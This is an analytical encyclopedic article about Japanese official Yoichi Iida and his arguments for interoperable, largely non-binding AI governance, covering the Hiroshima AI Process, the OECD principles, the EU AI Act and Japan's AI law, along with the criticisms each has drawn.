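# Yoichi Iida on interoperable AI governance and soft law

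## Who Yoichi Iida is and the frameworks he speaks about

Yoichi Iida is a Japanese government official who has chaired international talks on digital policy and artificial intelligence since 2016. He is best known for leading the G7 working group behind the Hiroshima AI Process, which in 2023 produced a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most capable AI systems. His central claim is that countries can keep different AI rules, some binding and some not, as long as the rules are transparent and compatible enough for one organisation to work under several of them. Iida and other officials call this interoperability. Digital Watch's *Multi-stakeholder Discussion on issues about Generative AI* (2023) transcribes a session in Kyoto in October 2023 where he explained the idea at length and gave predictability for companies and other users of AI as the main reason for it.

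### Career and offices

Iida came to AI through telecommunications. According to his Asia Tech x Singapore conference biography, *Yoichi Iida* (2025), he graduated in economics from the University of Tokyo in 1988 and joined the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, which later became part of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). From 1991 to 1993 he worked in the division of the OECD secretariat that now handles digital policy. The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. He served at the Japanese embassy in Germany from 1998 to 2001 and has concentrated on international digital policy since his return.

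Iida's influence comes from chairing working groups in bodies such as the G7, which work by consensus and where the chair steers the drafting before ministers see a text. He first did this on AI in 2016, when Japan hosted the G7. According to *Yoichi Iida*, his profile on the site of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), the working group on communications technology that he chaired proposed an international discussion of AI principles. In 2019 he chaired the Digital Economy Task Force of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, and led the talks that produced the G20 AI Principles. That November he was elected chair of the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, since renamed the Digital Policy Committee. The OECD describes the committee's job as developing "evidence-based policies and standards" for the digital transformation. He also co-chaired the steering committee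 of GPAI, a body for joint AI projects that began in 2020 and merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024.

Japan held the G7 presidency again in 2023, and Iida chaired the G7's digital and technology working group and a separate working group for the Hiroshima AI Process. He was also host-country co-chair of that year's Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the annual United Nations meeting on internet policy, according to an IGF session notice (2024).

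His titles have changed since then, and older pages still show the earlier ones. In Kyoto he introduced himself as assistant vice-minister at MIC, and he held the same rank in June 2024, when he presented the slides of *Japan's Efforts toward Global Governance of AI* (2024). By May 2025 he had become Special Policy Adviser to the Minister. Teramura and Iida's *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025), a slide deck from July, lists Yukio Teramura as assistant vice-minister. It lists Iida as adviser, chair of the OECD committee and chair of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, the countries and regions that have endorsed the process.

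Yoichi Iida shares his name with another Japanese government official, whose background is in economic security. Singapore International Cyber Week's *Mr Iida Yoichi* presents that official as Japan's National Cyber Director, in office since July 2025.

Governments and companies listen to Iida because of these offices, but the offices also give him a stake in the frameworks he speaks about. When he describes the Hiroshima AI Process as a success, or the OECD principles as a sound foundation, he is judging texts that he helped negotiate or that his own committee looks after.

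### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and codes that state expected conduct without legal penalties for ignoring them. A developer that disregards the Hiroshima code of conduct, for example, breaks no law, though it may lose some standing with governments and customers. Binding rules are laws and treaties that create enforceable duties. Iida's most frequent example is the EU AI Act, under which a company that puts a prohibited system on the European market can face a fine, wherever it is based.

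In practice, governments mix the two. The European Commission has supplemented the AI Act with a code of practice for providers of general-purpose models, and Iida has praised the Commission for being open to comments on the code, including from Japanese companies. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 but kept its largely non-binding approach.

### The OECD principles and the Hiroshima documents

The oldest text Iida refers to is the OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence of May 2019, usually called the OECD AI Principles. He traces it to Japan's proposal at the G7 in 2016. It sets out five values for AI systems: benefit to people and the planet, respect for human rights and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, covering research, data and computing resources, the regulatory environment,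 jobs and skills, and international cooperation. The G20 adopted principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019, which took the ideas well beyond the OECD's membership. The OECD revised its text in May 2024.

Those principles predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Iida recalled in Kyoto that generative AI had come up "all of a sudden" in March or April 2023, too late for the G7's digital ministers to deal with it properly when they met at the end of April. The G7 leaders therefore told ministers at the Hiroshima summit in May to continue the work until the end of the year, and named it the Hiroshima AI Process. Iida's working group held dozens of online meetings from June, and ministers published ten interim priorities in September.

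On 30 October 2023 the G7 issued 11 guiding principles for organisations developing advanced AI systems, the documents' term for the most capable foundation models and generative AI systems. The Code of Conduct came out alongside them and turns each principle into more specific actions. Iida's explanation for starting with developers was that the group regarded the development stage as the most urgent. Among other things, developers are to:

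- identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before its release;
- look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
- report publicly what a system can do, where its limits lie, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
- share information about incidents with other companies, governments, civil society and academia;
- disclose their policies for governance and risk management;
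- invest in security, including safeguards against insiders;
- help users to recognise AI-generated content, by watermarking or other techniques.

The other four items concern research on reducing risks, work on problems such as the climate crisis and global health, international technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

Two features of the list matter for the disputes over soft law. First, several items carry qualifiers such as "where appropriate" or "where technically feasible", and none sets a numerical threshold or a deadline, so developers have considerable room to decide what counts as enough. Second, the item on climate and health encourages companies to build more AI for certain purposes and has little to do with restraint. That fits Iida's account of what governance is for. He told the Kyoto audience that people will not be comfortable using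 a technology while they see unaddressed risks in it, and that the ultimate purpose of discussing risk is to make use of the technology.

On 1 December 2023 the G7's digital ministers combined the results into the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework. It has four parts: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, guiding principles for all AI actors, the Code of Conduct, and joint projects on technical problems such as disinformation. The principles for all actors repeat the 11 items for developers, to be applied as appropriate, and add a twelfth on digital literacy and sharing information about risks. The Friends Group followed in May 2024. In February 2025 the OECD launched the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publish how they apply the Code.

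### The EU AI Act and the AI summits

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It prohibits a few practices whose risk the EU considers unacceptable. High-risk systems may go on the market if they meet a list of requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have lighter disclosure duties, and the rest face no new obligations.

In June 2025, Iida moderated a panel in Norway that included Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser on international aspects of AI. According to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #30 High-level review of AI governance including the discussion* (2025), Heikkilä said that the EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI, not the technology itself, and that about 80%, perhaps 85%, of systems would be unaffected. Iida had similarly said in Kyoto, before the Act was final, that most AI in Europe would remain free from regulation. The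 percentage is the Commission's own estimate, and it counts systems without weighing their importance, so a hiring tool and a spam filter count equally. Heikkilä's description also omits the Act's separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the Hiroshima code.

Alongside these texts runs a series of intergovernmental AI summits. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *AI Diplomacy*, lists four:

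| Date | Place | Name | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom |
| May 2024 | Seoul | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea and United Kingdom |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France and India |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India |

The names suggest how the emphasis moved from safety towards use and development. Japan has taken part throughout and has committed to hosting a later summit, according to The Week's *How India, Japan forged a new AI pact* (2026). In a video message to the New Delhi meeting, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi (2026) called for "an interoperable ecosystem" that minimises the risks of AI. Iida thus uses the same vocabulary as the Japanese government, and it is often hard to tell his personal view from the official position.

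He also refers to the United Nations, chiefly to two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one led by the United States and one by China, and to the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in September 2024.

### The record of his talks

Most of Iida's public remarks on these frameworks are recorded in transcripts of IGF sessions and in slide decks. He moderated all of these sessions, which were held in Kyoto on 8 October 2023, in Riyadh on 16 December 2024 and in Norway on 25 and 26 June 2025. His own argument therefore appears mainly in his opening remarks and in a few sentences between speakers. In Kyoto, however, he began with a long account of the G7 talks and then apologised for running over time. In Norway, his clearest statement of the case for interoperability is a single sentence thanking Heikkilä.

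The decks are tidier but show less of his reasoning. They are mostly timelines, lists of principles and membership tables, and they are partly collective work. The July 2025 deck has two authors. In the June 2024 file, a speaker's note on the OECD principles begins "As Yoichi mentioned?", so someone else presumably wrote that note.

The transcripts are not fully reliable. Digital Watch, a site that covers digital policy, warns that it generates its reports automatically, and the IGF states that its captions are not an authoritative record. In the Kyoto transcript, Iida describes Japan and the United States as following a "non-binding software approach". He must have said "soft-law approach", because he contrasts it with Europe's "legally binding framework". Digital Watch's summary of the session repeats the mistake, saying that Japan pursued a "software approach".

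There are two transcripts of the session of 26 June 2025. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025) introduces Iida as a former "Assistant Prime Minister", while the Internet Governance Forum's captions correctly have "assistant vice minister". The Digital Watch transcript also attributes part of a speech by Melinda Claybaugh of Meta to Iida, and has him say he is "the director of the Global Governance Framework", a post that does not exist. But it is the better source for his key sentence, in which he tells Heikkilä what different jurisdictions need to pursue, because it includes the word missing from the forum's captions, "interoperability".

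Iida himself sometimes gets dates wrong too. In that session he said the EU AI Act was enacted in 2023, but the EU only reached political agreement on it that year and formally adopted it in 2024. He also said the Reporting Framework launched in 2024, but according to his July 2025 slides, the G7 settled the questionnaire in December 2024 and the framework launched in February 2025.

The previous day's session in Norway, covered in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* (2025), adds little on interoperability. Iida opened it as chair of the OECD committee, and the panel discussed a toolkit to help countries, especially developing ones, apply the OECD principles.

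The Riyadh captions, from the Internet Governance Forum (2024), are the weakest part of the record because distorted audio left many gaps, some of them in Iida's closing remarks. At one point he appears to say that "enforcement is very important" and that "we are working very hard on" it, which would be striking from a defender of voluntary rules. But the remark follows a badly broken passage by another speaker, and the surviving text doesn't show what he wanted to enforce or against whom.

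## The argument for interoperability between different AI rules

In the Kyoto session of 8 October 2023, which Digital Watch transcribed, Iida explained that Japan had begun its year as G7 chair with a more ambitious aim than interoperability. He settled on interoperability when the group could not agree.

### How the G7 talks changed direction

The working group spent early 2023 preparing for an April meeting of the G7's digital and technology ministers. Its members had very different approaches to AI rules. The Europeans were moving toward a binding law, while the United States, Japan and the others had non-binding approaches, "at least at the time", as Iida put it. Iida wanted to keep them all on the same policy direction, which for him meant Japan's. He began by encouraging the Europeans to acknowledge the importance of an open environment for innovation, based on soft law. He thought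 this was possible because, by the Europeans' own account, their Act would not regulate most AI systems.

Because the Europeans were still debating the Act among themselves, Iida found it "a little bit difficult" to reach what he called a landing point between the two approaches. So he changed the direction of the discussion. The group stopped trying to agree on one kind of rule and agreed that different kinds should work together.

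The ministers' declaration fits this account. Nishigata quotes its main passages in *Greetings from Hosting Government*, a slide deck from MIC. The ministers, who met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April, stressed the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks and recognised that approaches and policy instruments "may vary across G7 members". They also endorsed an action plan (Annex 5) on interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI", which included regulations, voluntary frameworks, technical standards and methods of checking AI systems. Under the plan they would seek to hold a workshop on risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes, and encourage developing economies to adopt the OECD principles. The G7 leaders repeated the point about interoperability in Hiroshima three weeks later.

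Part of Iida's first aim survived. In the annex, the ministers wrote of "open and enabling environments for responsible AI innovation", which is close to the wording he says he had urged on the Europeans, but they left out the claim that soft law is the way to create such environments. The account of the failed first attempt comes only from Iida, who chaired the talks and gave it five months later. A European negotiator might describe the attempt differently.

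### The steps of the argument

Iida has never set the argument out in full. Put together from Kyoto and from the Internet Governance Forum session in Norway in June 2025, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Countries have different backgrounds and different social and economic conditions, so their AI rules will differ.
2. Companies and other users of AI work across borders and need to predict what each set of rules will ask of them.
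3. They can do so only if each framework is transparent and connects with the others.
4. Governments should therefore keep their different rules, make them transparent and compatible, and rest them on a common foundation.

Iida strengthened the first step of the argument between the two sessions. In Kyoto he described differences that the negotiators had run into, but in Norway he said that approaches "have to be different", which implies that the differences should be respected. Hiroki Habuka, a Japanese legal scholar, offers a reason for them in *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. The EU treats AI that evaluates people, such as in hiring or credit scoring, as high-risk and requires human oversight of it, while Japan leaves such uses to its existing labour and financial laws. Habuka traces this partly to culture, since he thinks the Japanese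 are more at ease with a "horizontal relationship" between humans and AI, and he regards neither approach as inherently better.

Different social conditions may justify different rules for hiring tools. It is harder to see why they would call for different answers on whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because the danger crosses borders and the model is the same everywhere. Some differences also come from ordinary politics. The United States revoked its main executive order on AI safety in January 2025 because a new president took office, though American society had not changed much since the order was issued.

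In the third step of the argument, transparency does less than Iida suggests. A company may know exactly what two regulators want and still have to do the compliance work twice, or find that one product cannot satisfy both. In Kyoto, he mentioned interoperability, transparency and predictability together, as if interoperability produced the other two. Clear rules are enough for predictability, but reducing companies' work requires compatible rules, which are much harder for governments to deliver.

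Iida suggested in Norway that the common foundation would "probably" consist of human-centred and democratic values, with transparency, accountability and data protection. Even agreement at that level has become difficult. In *AIを含むデジタル分野のガバナンス議論の状況*, a Japanese slide deck on the state of digital governance talks, Iida (2025) records that the G20's digital ministers failed to issue a joint declaration in September 2025 because the United States and others objected. South Africa, which held the chair, issued a statement in its own name.

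### What interoperability could mean

Engineers use "interoperability" to describe the ability of separate systems to exchange data. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in AI Governance* points out that the term has no agreed meaning in governance. It could mean at least three things there, which differ considerably in what governments would have to do.

The least demanding kind of interoperability is a shared vocabulary and shared principles. Regulators in Tokyo and Brussels would mean the same thing by "risk assessment" or "incident" and would aim at similar goals, but a company would still deal with each of them separately. A more useful kind would let a company test a model once, write up the results once, and use that file under several regimes. The most demanding kind is mutual acceptance of compliance, where a regulator accepts compliance with another country's rules as compliance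 with its own. Governments do this for some industrial products, usually by treaty and after years of work on each other's testing bodies.

Iida clearly supports shared vocabulary and principles, which is what his common foundation amounts to. Hiroshi Yoshida, another Japanese official, described the Hiroshima process similarly at ITU's *AI Governance Day* in 2024, saying that interoperable rules do not require every country to take the same action.

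Reusable documents also have support, though more of it comes from the projects around Iida than from his own remarks. The ministers wrote in 2023 that their tools could allow "comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". In his slides, Iida describes work to match the Code of Conduct with the AI governance guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. He judges their main contents equivalent, although the guide also addresses governments, and the aim is to harmonise the two in practice. The slides also quote a memorandum in which Japan and the United States plan to promote understanding of each other's AI guidelines, with the aim of harmonising practices.

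The possible certification schemes in Annex 5 come closest to mutual acceptance, but they were only a topic for a workshop. Iida did not ask the EU in Kyoto or Norway to accept compliance with the Code of Conduct in place of compliance with its Act, and the EU would be unlikely to agree. Heikkilä, the Commission's adviser, told the Norway session that the EU takes part in international talks partly to ensure that their conclusions are compatible with its own regulation, which suggests that it would want the international texts adjusted to fit the Act.

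### One risk assessment under two regimes

Suppose, for example, that a developer in Tokyo plans to release a general-purpose model in Japan and the EU, and that the model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. Before release, the developer's staff test whether the model helps people write malicious software. They record the tests, the results, the safeguards they added and why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

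The developer can use this file for the Hiroshima side almost directly. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* asks structured questions built around the Code's 11 actions, and the file answers those on identifying and reducing risk. Much of the same evidence serves in Brussels, because the Act also requires providers of such models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. After that the two sides diverge:

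| Matter | Code of Conduct and its questionnaire | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the model | Public, in as much detail as the company chooses | Technical documentation with prescribed contents, available to the Commission's AI Office |
| Training data and copyright | General safeguards for personal data and intellectual property | A copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
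| Serious incidents | Encouragement to share information | A duty to report to the AI Office without undue delay |
| Failure to comply | No legal penalty | Possible fine |

The unit of reporting differs too. The Act's duties apply to a particular model, but most companies have answered the Hiroshima questionnaire about their practices as a whole. Among the first 24 reports, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted 13 that were company-wide, ten that mixed company policy with details of particular models, and only one that focused on models. The developer in the example would have to go back to its internal file, because its published Hiroshima report would probably contain too little about the new model.

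Even a perfect Hiroshima report would not establish that a developer complies with European law. On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the EU's own code of practice for general-purpose models is an "adequate tool" for demonstrating compliance, according to the law firm Metaverse Law. The Hiroshima code has no such status. The EU's obligations for these models began to apply the next day, and the AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. So the developer saves on testing, which may well be the expensive part, but must still do the European legal work.

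Habuka finds the same pattern in the rules for high-risk systems. Japan's voluntary guidelines for business and the Act contain largely the same elements of good practice, such as risk management and documentation, but this overlap does not remove a difference in enforcement. In the EU, failing to follow the prescribed process can itself lead to enforcement, while Japanese authorities act under existing laws, usually after harm has occurred.

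### The summits and the United Nations

Iida tends to present AI governance as one continuous history, and he opened the Norway session with a short version. It begins with Japan's G7 proposal in 2016, continues through the OECD principles, the Global Partnership on AI, UNESCO's work on ethics, the EU AI Act and the Hiroshima process, and ends at the United Nations with the two General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact. In this account, Japan made the first move, and the binding Act and the voluntary codes look like contributions to one project. A critic might see them as competing answers to the same question.

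The AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris are missing from it. Heikkilä named all three a few minutes later when he listed the EU's activities. The timeline in Iida's November 2025 slides, which covers the G7, the G20 and the OECD, also omits them. Iida has mentioned the summits elsewhere. In Riyadh he asked the French ambassador about the aims of the Paris meeting, and in Norway he spoke of high expectations for the one in India. But he treats them as events that others hold. The omission is odd, since the OECD launched the Hiroshima Reporting Framework at the Paris summit, as Bogen and colleagues note.

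No known transcript has Iida speaking at the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits. He may still have attended, but his view of them has to be drawn from passing remarks he made elsewhere. Another official represented the ministry on this subject at Paris. *Voluntary AI Commitments at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an event page from the European think tank interface, lists Takuo Imagawa, a vice-minister at MIC, on a 10 February panel about the Hiroshima process and the safety commitments companies had made at Seoul. The panel's topics included how these efforts relate to each other, which is Iida's theme.

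Iida's slides list the UN compact's plans for AI, which are an international scientific panel, a global dialogue on AI governance, and options for funding to help countries build skills. In Norway he called the UN's role very important and immediately added that governments must avoid duplication and concentrate their efforts where they work best. Heikkilä was blunter. He thought the growing number of forums was unsustainable and wanted the UN dialogue to take place on the margins of existing meetings. Their caution makes sense for officials who work mainly through the G7 and the OECD, but a government outside those bodies may well see the UN as the one place where it has a vote.

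### Fragmentation and inclusion

The deepest objection came from the French ambassador on Iida's panel at the Internet Governance Forum in Riyadh in December 2024. The ambassador said that if governments let AI governance fragment, there will be "a race to the bottom, a race to the worst". Countries are competing for the industry, and each has a reason to offer the weakest rules. The ambassador valued the OECD's work but also wanted a universal conversation.

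Whether interoperability helps with this depends on which kind governments choose. Reusable documents should help a little, because they make strict rules cheaper to comply with and so give companies less reason to avoid countries that have them. Mutual acceptance could make the race worse. If every regulator accepted every other regulator's approval, companies would seek approval in the most lenient country and sell everywhere. Only a minimum standard enforced by all the countries would prevent that, and Iida's common foundation consists of values, with no minimum that a regulator could check. He did not discuss this problem in Riyadh. As far as the damaged captions show, he closed by hoping for an AI ecosystem that is open, free and "not fragmented".

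Meta's complaint is more practical. Its representative in Riyadh saw growing agreement on safety but said that discussions of privacy, copyright, technical standards and ordinary AI systems were not connected. In Norway, Melinda Claybaugh of Meta described an "incredible proliferation" of frameworks and asked governments to connect their existing principles instead of adding more. A large company gains from fewer and more uniform rules, and Meta's own participation in shared frameworks has been selective. In Riyadh it called itself an early adopter of the G7 code, yet Iida's slides do not list it among the 20 organisations that had filed Hiroshima reports by June 2025.

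Iida agreed with Claybaugh about fragmentation. He pointed to the OECD's planned toolkit and the Hiroshima reports as steps from principle to practice, but conceded that the reports were "a little bit difficult" to read and understand. Audrey Plonk of the OECD had given a fuller reply in Riyadh, saying that her team had mapped the Reporting Framework to other codes of conduct so that people could compare companies "apples-to-apples". This mapping addresses the complaint about unconnected codes of conduct, but it does not help with copyright or privacy, where the disagreements are about substantive law.

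Brazil and India have asked for something different. According to Digital Watch's machine-generated summary of the Kyoto session, Luciano Mazza de Andrade of Brazil's foreign ministry suggested that Japan talk more with other international organisations to avoid fragmented initiatives, and that governments build momentum for an inclusive dialogue at the UN. Mazza also warned that models trained mainly on English data may not fit the realities of developing countries. In Norway, Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry said that a few companies in a few countries hold the real power in AI, and that Global South countries need a place in decision-making. Singh's requests included access to at least 50,000 advanced chips, training data from across the world, and help for regulators who cannot yet test whether a system meets a standard.

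Iida has accepted the criticism in general terms. He told the Kyoto audience that the G7 is a small group and that the session was one of its first steps towards partners outside it. In Norway, he predicted that inclusivity would be one of the key words of the coming months. But the G7 had already been drafting for four months when the Kyoto session took place, and it published the Code three weeks later, so outsiders had little chance to shape it. More fundamentally, interoperability solves a problem for companies that operate under several sets of rules. A country without chips, suitable data or a regulator that can run tests gains little from better connections between Japanese and EU rules. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (2026), a United Nations University report based on studies of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, lists limited engagement with the Global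 South among the gaps holding interoperability back.

### How well the frameworks match so far

Comparing the documents is the most direct test of Iida's claim. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) compared the Code of Conduct and the rules of Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found significant overlap and concluded that the frameworks are highly interoperable. They also found that Article 56 of the AI Act allows international approaches to shape the EU's codes of practice, so the EU could refer to the Hiroshima code or borrow from it.

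Their result needs some discounting, because for each jurisdiction they picked the documents closest to the Code in structure and function, which made a good deal of overlap likely. They also compared what the texts cover, which is evidence for shared principles but much weaker evidence that a company could reuse its paperwork. They acknowledge that the Code's lack of specificity limits its practical use, and they recommend a glossary so that its terms mean the same thing across the G7. If the G7 still needs one, it has not fully achieved even the least demanding kind of interoperability.

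The comparison, which Habuka and Socol de la Osa finished in 2024, also went out of date quickly. By the end of January 2025, Canada's AI bill had died in parliament and the new American president had revoked the executive order they discuss. Anyone who maps one framework onto another has to keep redoing the work, and many such maps already exist. In *Policy Alignment* (2024), Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, examined the documentation that eight frameworks expect for foundation models and warned of an "incoherent patchwork" if governments fail to coordinate. A group of experts in Tokyo has proposed a "dynamic" map because, as they explain in ITU Association of Japan's *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center* (2025), practitioners still struggle despite the many maps based on the OECD, American, EU and Hiroshima texts.

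In the Action Plan 2026, adopted in Tokyo on 16 March, the countries of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced a "group study on interoperability". Volunteers will compare the Hiroshima process with their own governance frameworks, or compare two other frameworks. MIC, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea lead the study. The Singaporean agency will work with MIC on matching the Code to an expanded version of the ASEAN guide. The school will compare the Reporting Framework with the systems that govern schools and their accreditation, looking for gaps and ways to reduce duplicate reporting. It plans a working paper in 2026.

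This is a modest start for a group of 66 countries and regions. The ASEAN comparison could help companies in a large market whose governments are still working out their approach. But it compares two voluntary texts, so neither side has to give up any legal power. Iida turned to interoperability because of a harder case, a voluntary code alongside a binding European law, and the plan's list of projects doesn't include a comparison with the EU AI Act.

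## The argument for non-binding rules and its critics

Interoperability leaves open whether a country's own rules should be binding. Iida has defended soft law as the right choice for Japan, usually without attacking Europe's different approach. But according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Nippon.com report of 27 November, Japan will now add penalties to an AI law that had none when parliament passed it 18 months earlier.

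### Innovation as the aim

Iida's case for non-binding rules, as he made it in Kyoto in October 2023, starts from his view that innovation needs an open environment. The strongest form of this argument is that nobody knows in advance which uses of a new technology will turn out well, so a detailed law will block some good ones before anyone has tried them. Speed matters too, since generative AI had arrived too late for the G7's digital ministers to deal with at their April meeting. Some of the risks also had no clear solution yet, which made it hard to write a law stating what companies must do. If the G7 countries had required reliable watermarks on AI-written text in 2023, for example, engineers could not have delivered them.

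The European experience supports Iida's argument that non-binding rules are faster to produce than laws. In *AI原則に関する国際的議論の推移とCAI(欧州評議会AI委員会）オブザーバとしての立場* (2022), a Japanese slide deck on the international AI talks, he noted that the European Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021 and that some people expected it to take several years, as the EU's data protection law had taken from 2012 to 2016. The AI Act took until 2024, partly because legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the original proposal had barely covered. The G7 produced its Code of Conduct about five months after the Hiroshima summit.

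There is less evidence for the claim about innovation. The OECD's database of national policies attributes Japan's 2025 law to delays in developing and using AI at home and to public concern about its risks. Both problems arose while Japan relied on guidelines, and nearly a decade of soft law had evidently not been enough to make Japan a leader in AI or reassure its public. But a binding law might have made the delays worse, and they may have had more to do with a lack of money or engineers, or with cautious managers, than with regulation.

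Iida treats reducing risk as a way to get people to use AI. He said so in Kyoto, and in Norway in June 2025 he again described the aim of governance as using the technology "as much as possible, but also without concern". This approach works reasonably well for risks that put users off, such as a chatbot that invents medical advice, but less well for dangers to people who never chose to use the system. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a hospital, its patients may not be customers of any AI company, and the attack may do little to discourage people who are.

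### The risks he names

The risks Iida named in Kyoto were mainly disinformation and a lack of transparency. No known transcript shows him discussing the loss of human control over AI or the use of AI to kill large numbers of people.

That doesn't show that he ignores them. Under the Code of Conduct his group negotiated, developers should pay attention to chemical, biological and nuclear risks, to offensive cyber capabilities, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. In his 2022 slides, Iida also listed the eight principles for AI research that Japan had proposed to the G7 in 2016, including that humans should be able to control AI systems and that the systems should not endanger the lives of users or third parties. A moderator's choice of examples is also weak evidence of his concerns. Still, disinformation and poor transparency are risks for which voluntary measures look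 fairly reasonable. The case for soft law is harder to make for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and he has not made it in public.

### How agile governance works

The Japanese government justifies soft law more broadly through agile governance, the idea of setting goals and revising guidance often, with companies and others taking part, instead of fixing detailed rules in advance. The economy ministry, METI, developed most of the theory from 2020 onwards. Iida's remarks are consistent with this government doctrine, which he did not invent.

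It works as a cycle:

1. An organisation analyses the conditions it works in and the risks of its AI system.
2. It sets goals, such as a maximum rate of serious errors.
3. It designs the technical and management arrangements to meet them.
4. It runs the system and monitors the results.
5. It evaluates whether the arrangements worked, and tells the people affected what it found.
6. It improves the arrangements, and returns to the first step if the conditions or the risks have changed.

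A bank might discover at the fourth step that its customer chatbot misstates loan terms. It could then limit the chatbot to approved texts and measure the errors again. The government is supposed to go through a similar cycle with its own guidance, using what companies have learned.

The weak point is that the government depends on developers for information. The bank will probably notice complaints about loan terms and has a reason to fix them, but a developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model has a reason to keep quiet, and then the government has nothing to evaluate. Frequent revision also conflicts with predictability, which was Iida's main reason for interoperability, because companies find it harder to predict guidance that changes every year. In his 2022 slides, Iida calls for an environment that is predictable, stable and flexible, but does not explain how to combine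 these qualities.

### Japan's guidelines, law and Basic Plan

MIC and METI published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, replacing older guidance that included texts based on MIC's 2017 and 2018 drafts. The ministries had updated the new guidelines by March 2025. The guidelines are meant for developers, companies that provide AI services, and businesses that use them. They cover most of the same topics as the OECD principles, and in them the ministries also ask developers of advanced AI systems to follow the Hiroshima documents. A company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty under them, but must still obey existing laws on matters such as privacy and product safety.

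Japan was not certain to keep this approach. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government signalled in early 2024 that it preferred strong AI regulation. But the law that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 was mild. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* calls it an "innovation-first" blueprint and a significant transition from soft law, though the law departs from soft law more in form than in content. The official English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), has 28 articles and no chapter on penalties. Its four chapters cover general provisions, basic measures, a national AI plan, and a headquarters for AI strategy.

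Japan's AI law assigns most of the work to the state. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that many provisions are guidelines for national and local government, and that foreign companies should expect the law to apply to them too. Businesses must cooperate with government measures. The government must draw up guidelines in line with international norms, and it can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies guidance or advice. It cannot use the law to fine a company or take a model off the market. By contrast, South Korea's AI law, passed a few months earlier, includes small fines.

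Iida told the Norway session, a month after the vote, that the law contained "a lot of reflections" of the OECD principles. This is plausible because the principles cover research, skills and international cooperation as well as transparency and safety. But it is little evidence of whether the law is strong enough, since a government can follow the principles with or without penalties. Iida chaired the OECD's digital committee and made the remark while thanking an OECD official.

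The law came fully into force on 1 September 2025, and in December the government adopted the AI Basic Plan that the law requires. The plan's principles include promoting innovation while reducing risks, and an "agile" method of responding to change. Six months later the government was already revising the plan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, a news agency story from June 2026, reports that the draft revision highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The government planned to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers, and to support technology that detects AI-generated content. It wanted cabinet approval soon after a public consultation.

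A legislature could not easily have moved so fast, so the draft is good evidence that soft law adapts. It is weaker evidence that soft law provides protection, because the reported measures depend on cooperation from companies, and the company the government had in mind is American. If that company had refused, a newer version of the plan would not have given Japanese officials any more power over it.

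### The European case for binding rules

At an Internet Governance Forum session in Norway, Iida asked Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission about the view that the AI Act is too strict, which he presented as something "people say" without endorsing it. Besides pointing to the Act's limited reach, Heikkilä replied that it applies equally to European, Asian and American companies that sell in the EU, so a careful company does not lose business to a careless one. He added that the Act gives the EU one set of rules. Without it, he said, the member states would have regulated AI anyway, and companies would have faced a patchwork of national laws.

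This last argument is a good one for Europe but doesn't apply to Japan, which has a single national legislature and no patchwork to prevent. The point about careful companies applies everywhere. Testing costs money and delays a release, and under voluntary rules a company's rivals can avoid both by not testing.

The two sides agree more than it seems on what rules are for. In his 2022 slides, Iida explains that the Commission wanted to increase users' trust and thereby strengthen AI use, innovation and investment in the EU, while protecting safety and fundamental rights. His own account of governance is similar. The two sides differ over whether people will trust a company's promise if nobody can enforce it. Public concern about AI in Japan, which has a soft-law system, suggests that such promises can build only so much trust, although people in countries with binding rules worry about AI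 too.

### Why the 80 percent says little about the most capable models

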